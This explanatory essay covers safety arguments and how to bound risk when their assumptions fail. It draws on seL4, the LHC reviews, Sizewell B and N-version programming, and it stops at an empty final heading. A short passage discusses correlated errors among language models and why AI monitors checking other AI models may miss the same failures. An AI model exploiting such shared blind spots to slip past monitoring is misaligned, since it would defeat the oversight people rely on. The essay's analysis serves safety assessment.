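# How safety arguments should handle the failure of their own background assumptions

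## What a safety argument takes for granted

A safety argument uses evidence and assumptions to support the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have long written such arguments for nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil platforms and military equipment. Since about 2024, AI companies and government researchers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Every safety argument relies on background assumptions that it does not establish, for instance that the test equipment worked or that the system will run in the conditions its designers had in mind. If one of these assumptions is false, the system may be dangerous even if the reasoning contains no errors. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs to know how much risk that possibility adds and what would limit it.

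### Safety cases and conditional guarantees

A safety case is a documented safety argument for one system, in one use and one environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) describes the usual structure. A claim states a property of the system. Evidence, such as test results, design documents or records from years of service, supports the claim. The argument explains why the evidence is enough.

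In a safety case for a passenger lift in an office block, the claim might be that the lift can carry eight people without injuring them. The evidence would include a load test on the cable and an inspection report on the emergency brake. The argument would be that the cable held several times the weight of eight people, and that the brake would stop the cabin if the cable broke. The system has to be "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment" under Bishop and Bloomfield's definition, and ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for equipment projects at the UK Ministry of Defence, has almost the same wording. The lift's safety case therefore no longer applies if the lift is moved to a warehouse.

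A safety argument is seldom a proof. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that certainty would require engineers to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, a potentially infinite search for which they have finite resources. Most steps are therefore inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim likely but not certain. It is also easy to make assumptions without noticing. One of Rushby's examples is an argument that some part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them, which works only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation.

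A proof gives engineers a conditional guarantee, which holds only if its stated assumptions hold. One example is the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do). Its developers proved, with a computer checking the steps, that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they did not prove, including about 340 lines of low-level code for one family of processors, some 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the correct working of the hardware. The developers don't consider the list a weakness, because a sceptic can examine a few short items instead of many thousands of lines of code. But they accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. For example, no proof about software can rule out a cosmic ray changing the contents of memory.

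### Four kinds of assumption

Any check on the evidence has to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement as proved. If the lift inspector's gauge passes some cables that have worn too thin, the paperwork will be in order but the cable may still snap. Rejecting some good cables wastes money but doesn't make the gauge unsound. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks most of the seL4 proof, and its designers kept the part that must be right as small as they could. The seL4 developers consider a failure there unlikely and advise anyone who is worried to look at the other assumptions first.

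A threat model lists the hazards, or the attackers and their powers, that an argument covers. The argument assumes that this list is complete. The lift's engineers may have planned for a broken cable, an overloaded cabin and a power cut without ever thinking of a fire that traps people between floors. Sometimes the gap is deliberate. The seL4 proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in its hardware model, and the developers know that real hardware has others, such as the time operations take.

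The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, and it may fail to match what people want. Suppose the lift's specification allows the doors to open only when the cabin is "at a floor", defined as within 20 centimetres of it. A passenger could trip over the step when the doors open, even though the lift has met its specification. According to Rushby, by 2015 investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements for systems that software implements, but none to faulty software.

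The argument also assumes that the environment is as described. This assumption fails if a tenant turns the fifth floor into a storeroom and wheels in pallets of paper that weigh far more than eight people. For seL4, it fails if the processor runs outside its rated conditions or a device overwrites the kernel's memory directly.

The boundaries between these kinds are loose, and an engineer could just as well count the pallets as a hazard missing from the threat model. Writing the assumption down matters more than classifying it. ASEMS suggests that project teams keep their assumptions in a separate document, and that people with direct knowledge of the subject review it well before the safety case report appears. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, similarly requires companies that sign it to state the foreseeable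 conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold, and to update their report on the model if one of those conditions occurs. An assumption that is true at release can become false later, and this requirement partly addresses a complaint by Feakins and colleagues. They find that much of the work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of release, whereas a traditional safety case runs from early design to decommissioning.

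### A bound on the total risk

Let H be the event that the system causes serious harm, say within one year of operation, and let A be the event that all the background assumptions hold. Either A is true or it is not, so the probability of harm splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this identity to correct a common misreading of risk estimates, with A standing for the soundness of a whole scientific argument. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has estimated only P(H | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over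 one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but upper limits are enough. Let ε be an upper limit on the risk if all the assumptions hold, δ an upper limit on the chance that at least one of them fails, and h an upper limit on the risk if that happens. Since P(A) cannot exceed 1, the first part of the sum is at most ε. The second part is at most δ times h. So:

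P(H) ≤ ε + δh

Suppose a proof or a long test campaign supports an ε of 10⁻⁶, the chance δ of a failed assumption is 10⁻², and the chance h that a failed assumption leads to harm is 0.1. Then δh is 10⁻³, and the bound is about the same. The table shows the effect of improving each number in turn.

| Change | ε | δ | h | Bound on P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.1 | 0.001001 |
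| Proof a thousand times stronger | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.1 | 0.001000001 |
| Risk after a failed assumption cut tenfold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.01 | 0.000101 |
| Chance of a failed assumption cut tenfold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.000101 |

The thousandfold improvement in the proof lowers the bound by only about 0.1 per cent. Even a perfect proof, with ε equal to zero, would leave a bound of one in a thousand. Cutting h tenfold, perhaps with a barrier that still works when the assumptions have failed, lowers the bound almost tenfold.

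Proof and testing still matter. If ε were one in ten, δh would add little to the total, and better testing would be the obvious priority. δh dominates only when ε is well below it, which is most likely where the stakes are very high and the claimed risk is tiny. One objection is that a flawed argument may also have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues grant this for risks in general. But an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go any lower, so almost any other value would raise the total.

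### Why the chances of failed assumptions add

The δ in the bound covers all the assumptions together, but engineers will usually judge them one at a time and can then add their estimates. If the chance of failure is 0.1% for the checker, 0.4% for the threat model, 0.2% for the specification and 0.3% for the environment, the chance that at least one fails is at most 1%, which is the value of δ in the example.

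This holds whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose two assumptions each fail with probability 1%. The chance that at least one fails is 1% if they always fail together, 1.99% if they are independent, and 2% if they never fail together. The sum is never too low, because it counts any overlap twice. In 1975, Adams and Levine gave the corresponding rule for logic in the philosophy journal *Synthese*: the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

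The drawback is that the sum grows with the number of assumptions. A hundred assumptions, each with a 1% chance of failure, give a δ of 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this kind of addition the "sum of doubts". It describes the method as rather pessimistic, but says it may suit small arguments whose parts all deserve high confidence.

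Adding also allows h to differ from one assumption to the next. With δ₁ and h₁ for the first assumption, δ₂ and h₂ for the second and so on, the bound becomes:

P(H) ≤ ε + δ₁h₁ + δ₂h₂ + …

This is often more informative than a single δ and h. A checker may accept a false statement that has no bearing on safety, so its h could be small. But if an attacker is searching for a gap in the threat model, h for that gap may be close to 1, because the attacker will target it. The assumption with the largest product of δ and h most needs attention.

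### Why the failure rates of safeguards do not simply multiply

Suppose that harm occurs only if two protective layers both fail. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If each layer fails once in 100 times, the result is one in 10,000 only if the failures are independent, with nothing shared that could bring both layers down.

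If two safety layers each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one in ten of each layer's failures comes from a power supply they share, that supply alone disables both once in 1,000 times. Adding the independent failures brings the total to about 1.08 in 1,000, nearly eleven times the rate for fully independent layers. If the layers always fail together, both fail once in 100 times, and the second layer adds no protection.

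A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards through one shared cause. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, specifies in its definition that the items "would otherwise be considered independent", which is when someone would have multiplied the failure probabilities. The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists design deficiencies, maintenance errors and natural phenomena among the causes. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in *Nuclear Safety*, reports that these failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy (duplicate equipment) for reliability, and that they contribute heavily to the risk from nuclear power plants. One remedy is diversity, the use of safeguards built differently so that they are less likely to fail together. For example, a reactor might shut down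 on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit.

AI developers also combine safeguards, and the same arithmetic applies to them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques against seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, so it does not estimate the correlation.

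Researchers have measured whether different AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

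Taking a vote among models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Legal questions and forecasts differ from safety failures, and these results don't measure how often two AI monitors would miss the same dangerous act. But they make independent errors a poor default assumption when one AI model checks another.

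### The two numbers a proof cannot supply

A better proof lowers ε but does not change δ or h, whose values in the worked example were made up. For a real system, evidence about δ might come from how often careful arguments have turned out to be flawed, or from reviewers who search a safety case for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in it might be wrong. To estimate h, someone has to suppose that an assumption is false and work out what would still keep the system from hurting people. Both tasks are hard because they concern failures that the makers of the argument did not expect. Where can engineers and AI developers get values of δ and h that they could defend?

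## The Large Hadron Collider and the chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues tried to estimate δ, the chance that a safety argument is flawed, and h, the risk if it is, for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which some people feared would destroy the Earth. The LHC, at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, collides protons at nearly the speed of light. Before it started in 2008, critics feared three disasters, all of which had been raised earlier about an American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC).

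A collision might create a microscopic black hole that settled inside the Earth and swallowed it. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter rich in strange quarks, which could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. Or it might shift empty space into a lower-energy state. This change, called vacuum decay, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

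### What the safety reviews argued

The official reviews relied heavily on cosmic rays, particles from space that sometimes strike the Earth with far more energy than any collider can supply. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its lifetime. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC experiments.

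In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used the same reasoning to quantify the risk. They started from an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. None of them set off vacuum decay, so the chance per collision should be below about 10⁻⁴⁷. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, which gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that it destroys the universe.

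Black holes were harder to rule out this way. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates flies on at great speed. The LHC's beams meet head-on, and some of what they create could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if a cosmic ray created it. But a neutral one from a cosmic ray would pass straight through, so the Earth's survival is no evidence that a neutral one from the LHC would be harmless.

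Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with a layered argument. Black holes this small should decay in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds, because quantum mechanics permits any decay that no conservation law forbids. If that is wrong and the black holes are stable, they should often carry a charge, and those produced by cosmic rays would have been stopping in the Earth and the Sun for billions of years without visible harm.

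If the black holes are somehow both stable and neutral, the danger depends on the distance below which gravity becomes much stronger than usual, as it does in the theories that allow such black holes. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones, but astronomers observe such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no distance is dangerous. Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they chose the pessimistic figure, assuming the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

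### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues praise the thoroughness of this work but object that its reassuring conclusion holds only if the argument is right, which leaves δh unknown.

To estimate δ, they divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. In a forecast of whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory might be Newton's laws. The model applies them to particular bodies, with measured positions, speeds and masses, and with a decision about which planets to leave out. The calculation then produces the answer. Theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, but the calculation has to be correct. If T, M and C stand for these three conditions, the chance that the argument is sound is:

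P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The middle term is conditional because a model built on a bad theory is less likely to be adequate. If the three terms are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance of a flaw is about 1.2%.

Risk analysts more often distinguish parameter uncertainty (the estimate of the asteroid's mass may be slightly off) from model uncertainty (the model may need to include another planet). Ord and colleagues find this distinction too crude because it omits wrong background theories and unnoticed mistakes. For example, an analyst who tries every plausible mass for the asteroid can still miss a sign error in the calculation.

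All three parts have failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity supplies extra heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

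### How often careful arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues first used retractions to estimate a general flaw rate. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

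"Probing the Improbable" bases its estimate of calculation errors on hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong despite strong reasons to get them right. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check, so the paper suggests a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription.

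Small error rates add up over a long argument. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz took about 30 steps to reach an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year in their analysis of strangelets at RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the limit.

These rates measure different things, so they are not interchangeable as values of δ. If δ includes every error, it could be 10% or more, but h is then very low because most errors are harmless. A rounding error, for example, rarely overturns a paper's conclusion. If δ includes only errors that would overturn the conclusion, it is much smaller and h is higher. Multiplying the first δ by the second h will overstate the risk.

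A biomedical retraction rate may also be a poor guide to a physics argument that many experts have checked, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may have fewer errors. But collider safety's own record isn't reassuring about δ. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning from survival. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if almost all planets are destroyed, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected limit for accelerators, 10⁻¹² per year, is still tiny, but it is more than twenty orders of magnitude weaker than the RHIC review's figure for vacuum decay.

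The argument about black holes changed too. The RHIC reviewers had found that gravity was far too weak to produce them. Theories with extra dimensions of space then made black holes conceivable at the LHC, and CERN's 2003 safety report argued instead that they would evaporate. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how later doubts about evaporation weakened that argument, before the layered argument replaced it in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) infers from this history that the question is more complex than it first appears, but not that the LHC is dangerous. The conclusion survived even though the reasons for it failed more than once, which suggests that δ was well above 1 in 1,000 and h was well below 1, though there are too few cases to show how far below.

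### What the LHC would have needed

Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, meaning the number killed multiplied by the chance of the disaster. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so δh must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if δ were only 1 in 10,000, h would have to be below 0.15%. They know of no argument that h is that low, and conclude that the 2008 report should not be the final word.

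The figure of 1,000 deaths is only an illustration, and a generous one. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) guesses that most people would tolerate no more than ten or so certain deaths from a physics experiment. If the limit were ten expected deaths, h would have to be below 0.0015%. Kent calculates that the strangelet limit of Dar and colleagues, which they described as "safe and stringent", allows up to 120 expected deaths over RHIC's ten years. But Kent stresses that such a limit is not an estimate of the true risk, which may be zero.

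### Independent arguments and independent reviewers

A second argument lowers δ if it can hold even if the first fails. Ord and colleagues commend Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers, each of which matters only if the previous one is wrong. The benefit is smaller if the layers share assumptions. Kent warns that the limits on RHIC's risk derived from cosmic rays still depended on theory about how strangelets form and slow down, so an error in the theory could undermine both the theoretical case and its supporting evidence. Giddings and Mangano reduced this overlap by basing their last layer on the behaviour of matter far outside the black hole, where the physics is well tested and the black hole's interior makes no difference.

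Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "blue" team assess the risk while a "red" team argues that the danger is real. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* likewise proposes a separate group to play devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they offer no measurements. Another suggestion is to test an argument's predictions. Ellis and colleagues had a good opportunity to do this because their argument against strangelet production assumed that collisions of heavy nuclei behave like an extremely hot furnace, in which a strangelet is as unlikely as an ice cube. About a thousand such collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first check.

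CERN's review process followed this advice only in part. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's Theory Division, including Mangano, whose paper supplied the main argument about black holes. Five outside scientists from CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then examined the review and the paper, and CERN reported that the full committee of 20 unanimously agreed with them. Their task was to give an independent opinion on the conclusions, which is less adversarial than a red team's task. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) later reworked the analysis for a proposed collider of much higher energy and considered several sources of black holes in space that earlier work had left out.

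### Confidence inside and outside an argument

None of this determines h. Setting it to 1 is the most cautious choice, and some reliability engineers treat doubt similarly, but with a δ of 1 in 10,000 it would rule out the LHC and probably every other experiment ever linked to a global disaster. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* argues, by contrast, that uncertainty is not evidence, since an unknown probability could be one in a hundred or one in a million. Ord and colleagues have therefore shown that the official argument leaves some possible risk unaddressed, but not that this risk is large.

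*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) suggests a way to estimate the risk if an argument is flawed. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it is much lower, because the model may have a bug or the modeller may be confused. If the model is worthless, we return to our prior, which is what we believed without it, perhaps 50%. With p for the prior probability of disaster, the total risk is roughly ε + δp. Someone who is 99% sure of a safety argument can therefore use it to cut the prior by a factor of at most about 100. Alexander applied this to online commenters who had put the chance of an LHC disaster as low as 1 in 10²⁵ because of cosmic rays, although the simple version of that argument had the gap about speed.

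This reasoning still allows very small probabilities when the prior is already small. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion before anyone builds a model. Someone may have rigged the draw, but they are no more likely to have rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. Ord and colleagues consider the fear that dropping a pencil might end the world. Nobody can exclude it, but with no plausible mechanism, keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out in the decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which applies similar reasoning to AI, replies that the objection that such reasoning forbids very small probabilities is irrelevant there, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny.

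Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a reported risk of one in a billion should stand, a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million raises the overall risk to about one in ten million.

The LHC differed from the lottery and pencil examples because physicists had described mechanisms for disaster and no symmetry made the prior small. The safe record of earlier colliders couldn't justify a small prior either, since there were few of them and survivors would see a safe record in any case. A low prior has to come from other knowledge, such as the general quantum-mechanical reasons for expecting black holes to decay. That is legitimate as long as nobody uses the same reasons to lower both δ and h.

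Suppose the argument from dense stars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the case for rapid decay still limits the risk to 1 in 100,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 100 million, or 65 expected deaths. This is well within the illustrative limit of 1,000 but above the ten or so that Kent thinks people would tolerate. Kent wants society to settle on acceptable limits before such an experiment, and to involve experts who have no stake in whether it goes ahead.

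## Reactor protection software at Sizewell B and claims that allow for doubt

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, began generating in February 1995 and is the UK's only operating pressurised water reactor, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025). Its engineers could run thousands of tests on the software that had to shut down the reactor in an emergency, unlike the physicists who reviewed the LHC, who could not test whether it would destroy the Earth. The engineers still had to decide how much doubt would remain after testing and how to allow for it.

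### Two ways to shut down the reactor

Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system runs on software, while the secondary system uses hard-wired circuits and does less. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

Nuclear engineers measure such a system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when it should. The original requirement for the primary system was 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The evidence included tests, analysis of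 the code and the quality of the development process.

The dispute became public in January 1993, when the British Computer Society sent the nuclear inspectorate an open letter. Wilkie (1993) reported on the letter in *The Independent*, in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*. The society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. A manager at Nuclear Electric, the company building the station, replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. Hansard (1993) records the official response two months later, which was that the inspectorate was already dealing with the safety issues in the letter and the company saw no need to change the primary system.

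The engineers resolved the problem by claiming a lower reliability for the software. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ would be enough for the primary system, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted this figure on qualitative evidence.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives 10⁻⁷ as the requirement for the two systems together. If the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands, the secondary may fail in no more than one in 10,000 of those cases. The engineers therefore needed evidence of how each system performs alone and how often both fail together. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) found that the failure rates assigned to shared causes, not random breakdowns, limited the reliability engineers could claim for the systems.

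### The limits of testing

Suppose a system has probability p of failing on each demand, independently of the others. The chance that it handles n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, this chance falls to 1% at 4,603 demands, and if p is higher, the chance is even lower. A run of 4,603 demands without failure therefore gives 99% confidence that p is below 0.001.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a plan for such a test, with 5,000 simulated demands, on a reactor's primary protection system. If the system fails on the 1,000th demand and the engineers fix the fault, the paper's rule requires the next test to run for 5,635 demands without failure, because an early failure lowers confidence in the software as a whole. Repeating the original test would be too lenient, since even a poor system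 will eventually pass given enough attempts. At Sizewell B, extensive testing after licensing supported the 10⁻³ claim with high confidence.

Stronger claims need proportionally longer tests. About 46,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of 10⁻⁴ at the same confidence, and 10⁻⁷ would take 46 million. The operator of Hinkley Point C, a newer British station, planned 50,000 tests, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. That is enough for a claim of about 10⁻⁴.

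The numbers are worse for systems that run continuously, such as flight controls. A common target for airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The target is not excessive, since it still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean test could show about it. If the failure rate is constant and the observer starts with no knowledge of it, then after t₀ hours without failure the chance of surviving another t hours is:

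t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, but only about a 0.1% chance of running a million. An even chance of running 10⁹ more hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one copy or 114 years on a thousand copies running in parallel.

A tester who already had good reason to trust the software could stop testing sooner, but most of the final confidence would then come from that earlier belief. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that other evidence can justify a strong enough belief. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12. A proof, like the one for seL4, also rests on background assumptions.

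In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any fixed numerical limit. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible, but these make doubts about the test equipment more important. The tests must also present each kind of demand as often as real operation would. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that a simulator must do more than produce inputs that the plant could have produced. Further test runs cannot reveal failures that the test equipment cannot detect or that occur only in situations the simulator never generates.

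### A worst case that includes the doubt

At one stage the reasoning at Sizewell B seemed to be that the assessors were fairly confident in 10⁻⁴, so they could claim only 10⁻³ and treat that figure as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked when this is legitimate.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this statement, the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system fails on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

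(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This is nearly the general bound ε + δh, with y as the risk if the argument is sound, x as the chance that it is not, and h set to 1. To claim a risk of 10⁻³ when y is 10⁻⁴, the expert needs an x of about 0.0009, which means 99.91% confidence that the argument is sound. With 99% confidence, the expert cannot claim a risk below one in 100, even if y is zero.

Bishop and colleagues consider this too pessimistic to be useful by itself, but a little testing changes the result a lot. A system that fails on every demand would fail the first test, so a single success rules out the worst case. The table gives their results for an expert who starts with 90% or 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0005.

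| Demands without failure | Worst case, starting from 90% confidence | Worst case, starting from 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

Fifty test demands without a failure would show very little on their own, but here they reduce the worst case for the expert who is 99% confident from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,700, because they count against the possibilities that made the original figure so high. This works only if the tests are representative and someone correctly judges every result.

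The worst case never falls below 0.0005, however long the system runs without a failure, because the expert has given no reason to expect anything better. It can fall lower if the expert also gives some chance that the system has no faults. If the expert's 99% confidence includes 90% confidence that the system is faultless, 100 demands without a failure reduce the worst case to 0.00008.

This method is an example of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from one complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The conservative version considers every prior that fits the few beliefs the expert is willing to state, updates each on the test results and reports the worst answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that these answers approach those of ordinary Bayesian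 inference as the expert specifies more of the prior.

The worst prior depends on the question. An operator may want to know the chance that a system will survive all the demands in its lifetime. Bishop and colleagues warn that it would be wrong to calculate this from their worst case for a single demand, and the 2025 paper derives the worst case for a series of future demands directly. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to claims that a system is at least as safe as one already proven in use.

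The operating records may themselves be uncertain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers how to assess software for self-driving vehicles when assessors aren't sure which kinds of failure occurred. In an example with two failures, the assessor calculates the confidence for each way of dividing them between two kinds and uses the lowest result. This can be too cautious to be useful, because under one set of assumptions confidence stays at zero however many correct classifications follow.

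### Why separately written programs fail together

Testing one program could support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³ or perhaps 10⁻⁴, but Sizewell B needed 10⁻⁷ from its two systems together. If diverse systems failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure probabilities. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote on the programs' outputs.

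Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran a million tests on them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

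Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is difficult, and each of two versions fails on 10% of the difficult demands and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. But when the first version fails, the demand must be difficult, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too. They therefore fail together once in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

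Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work, and stressed that it examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Diversity can still help when failures are correlated. In the example above, the second version cuts the failure rate tenfold, though not a thousandfold. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) adds that Airbus flight controls had flown for a vast number of hours with apparently no critical failure where the software was diverse.

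The benefit for a particular system is hard to predict. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated faults. After Sizewell B, an official study group chaired by Littlewood reviewed the use of safety-critical computers. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), calls claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they rely on complete independence between software systems.

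Interest in the method has recently revived because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes. This removes the old objection about cost, but the versions can still share mistakes, because language models also tend to make the same ones.

### A backup that may be perfect

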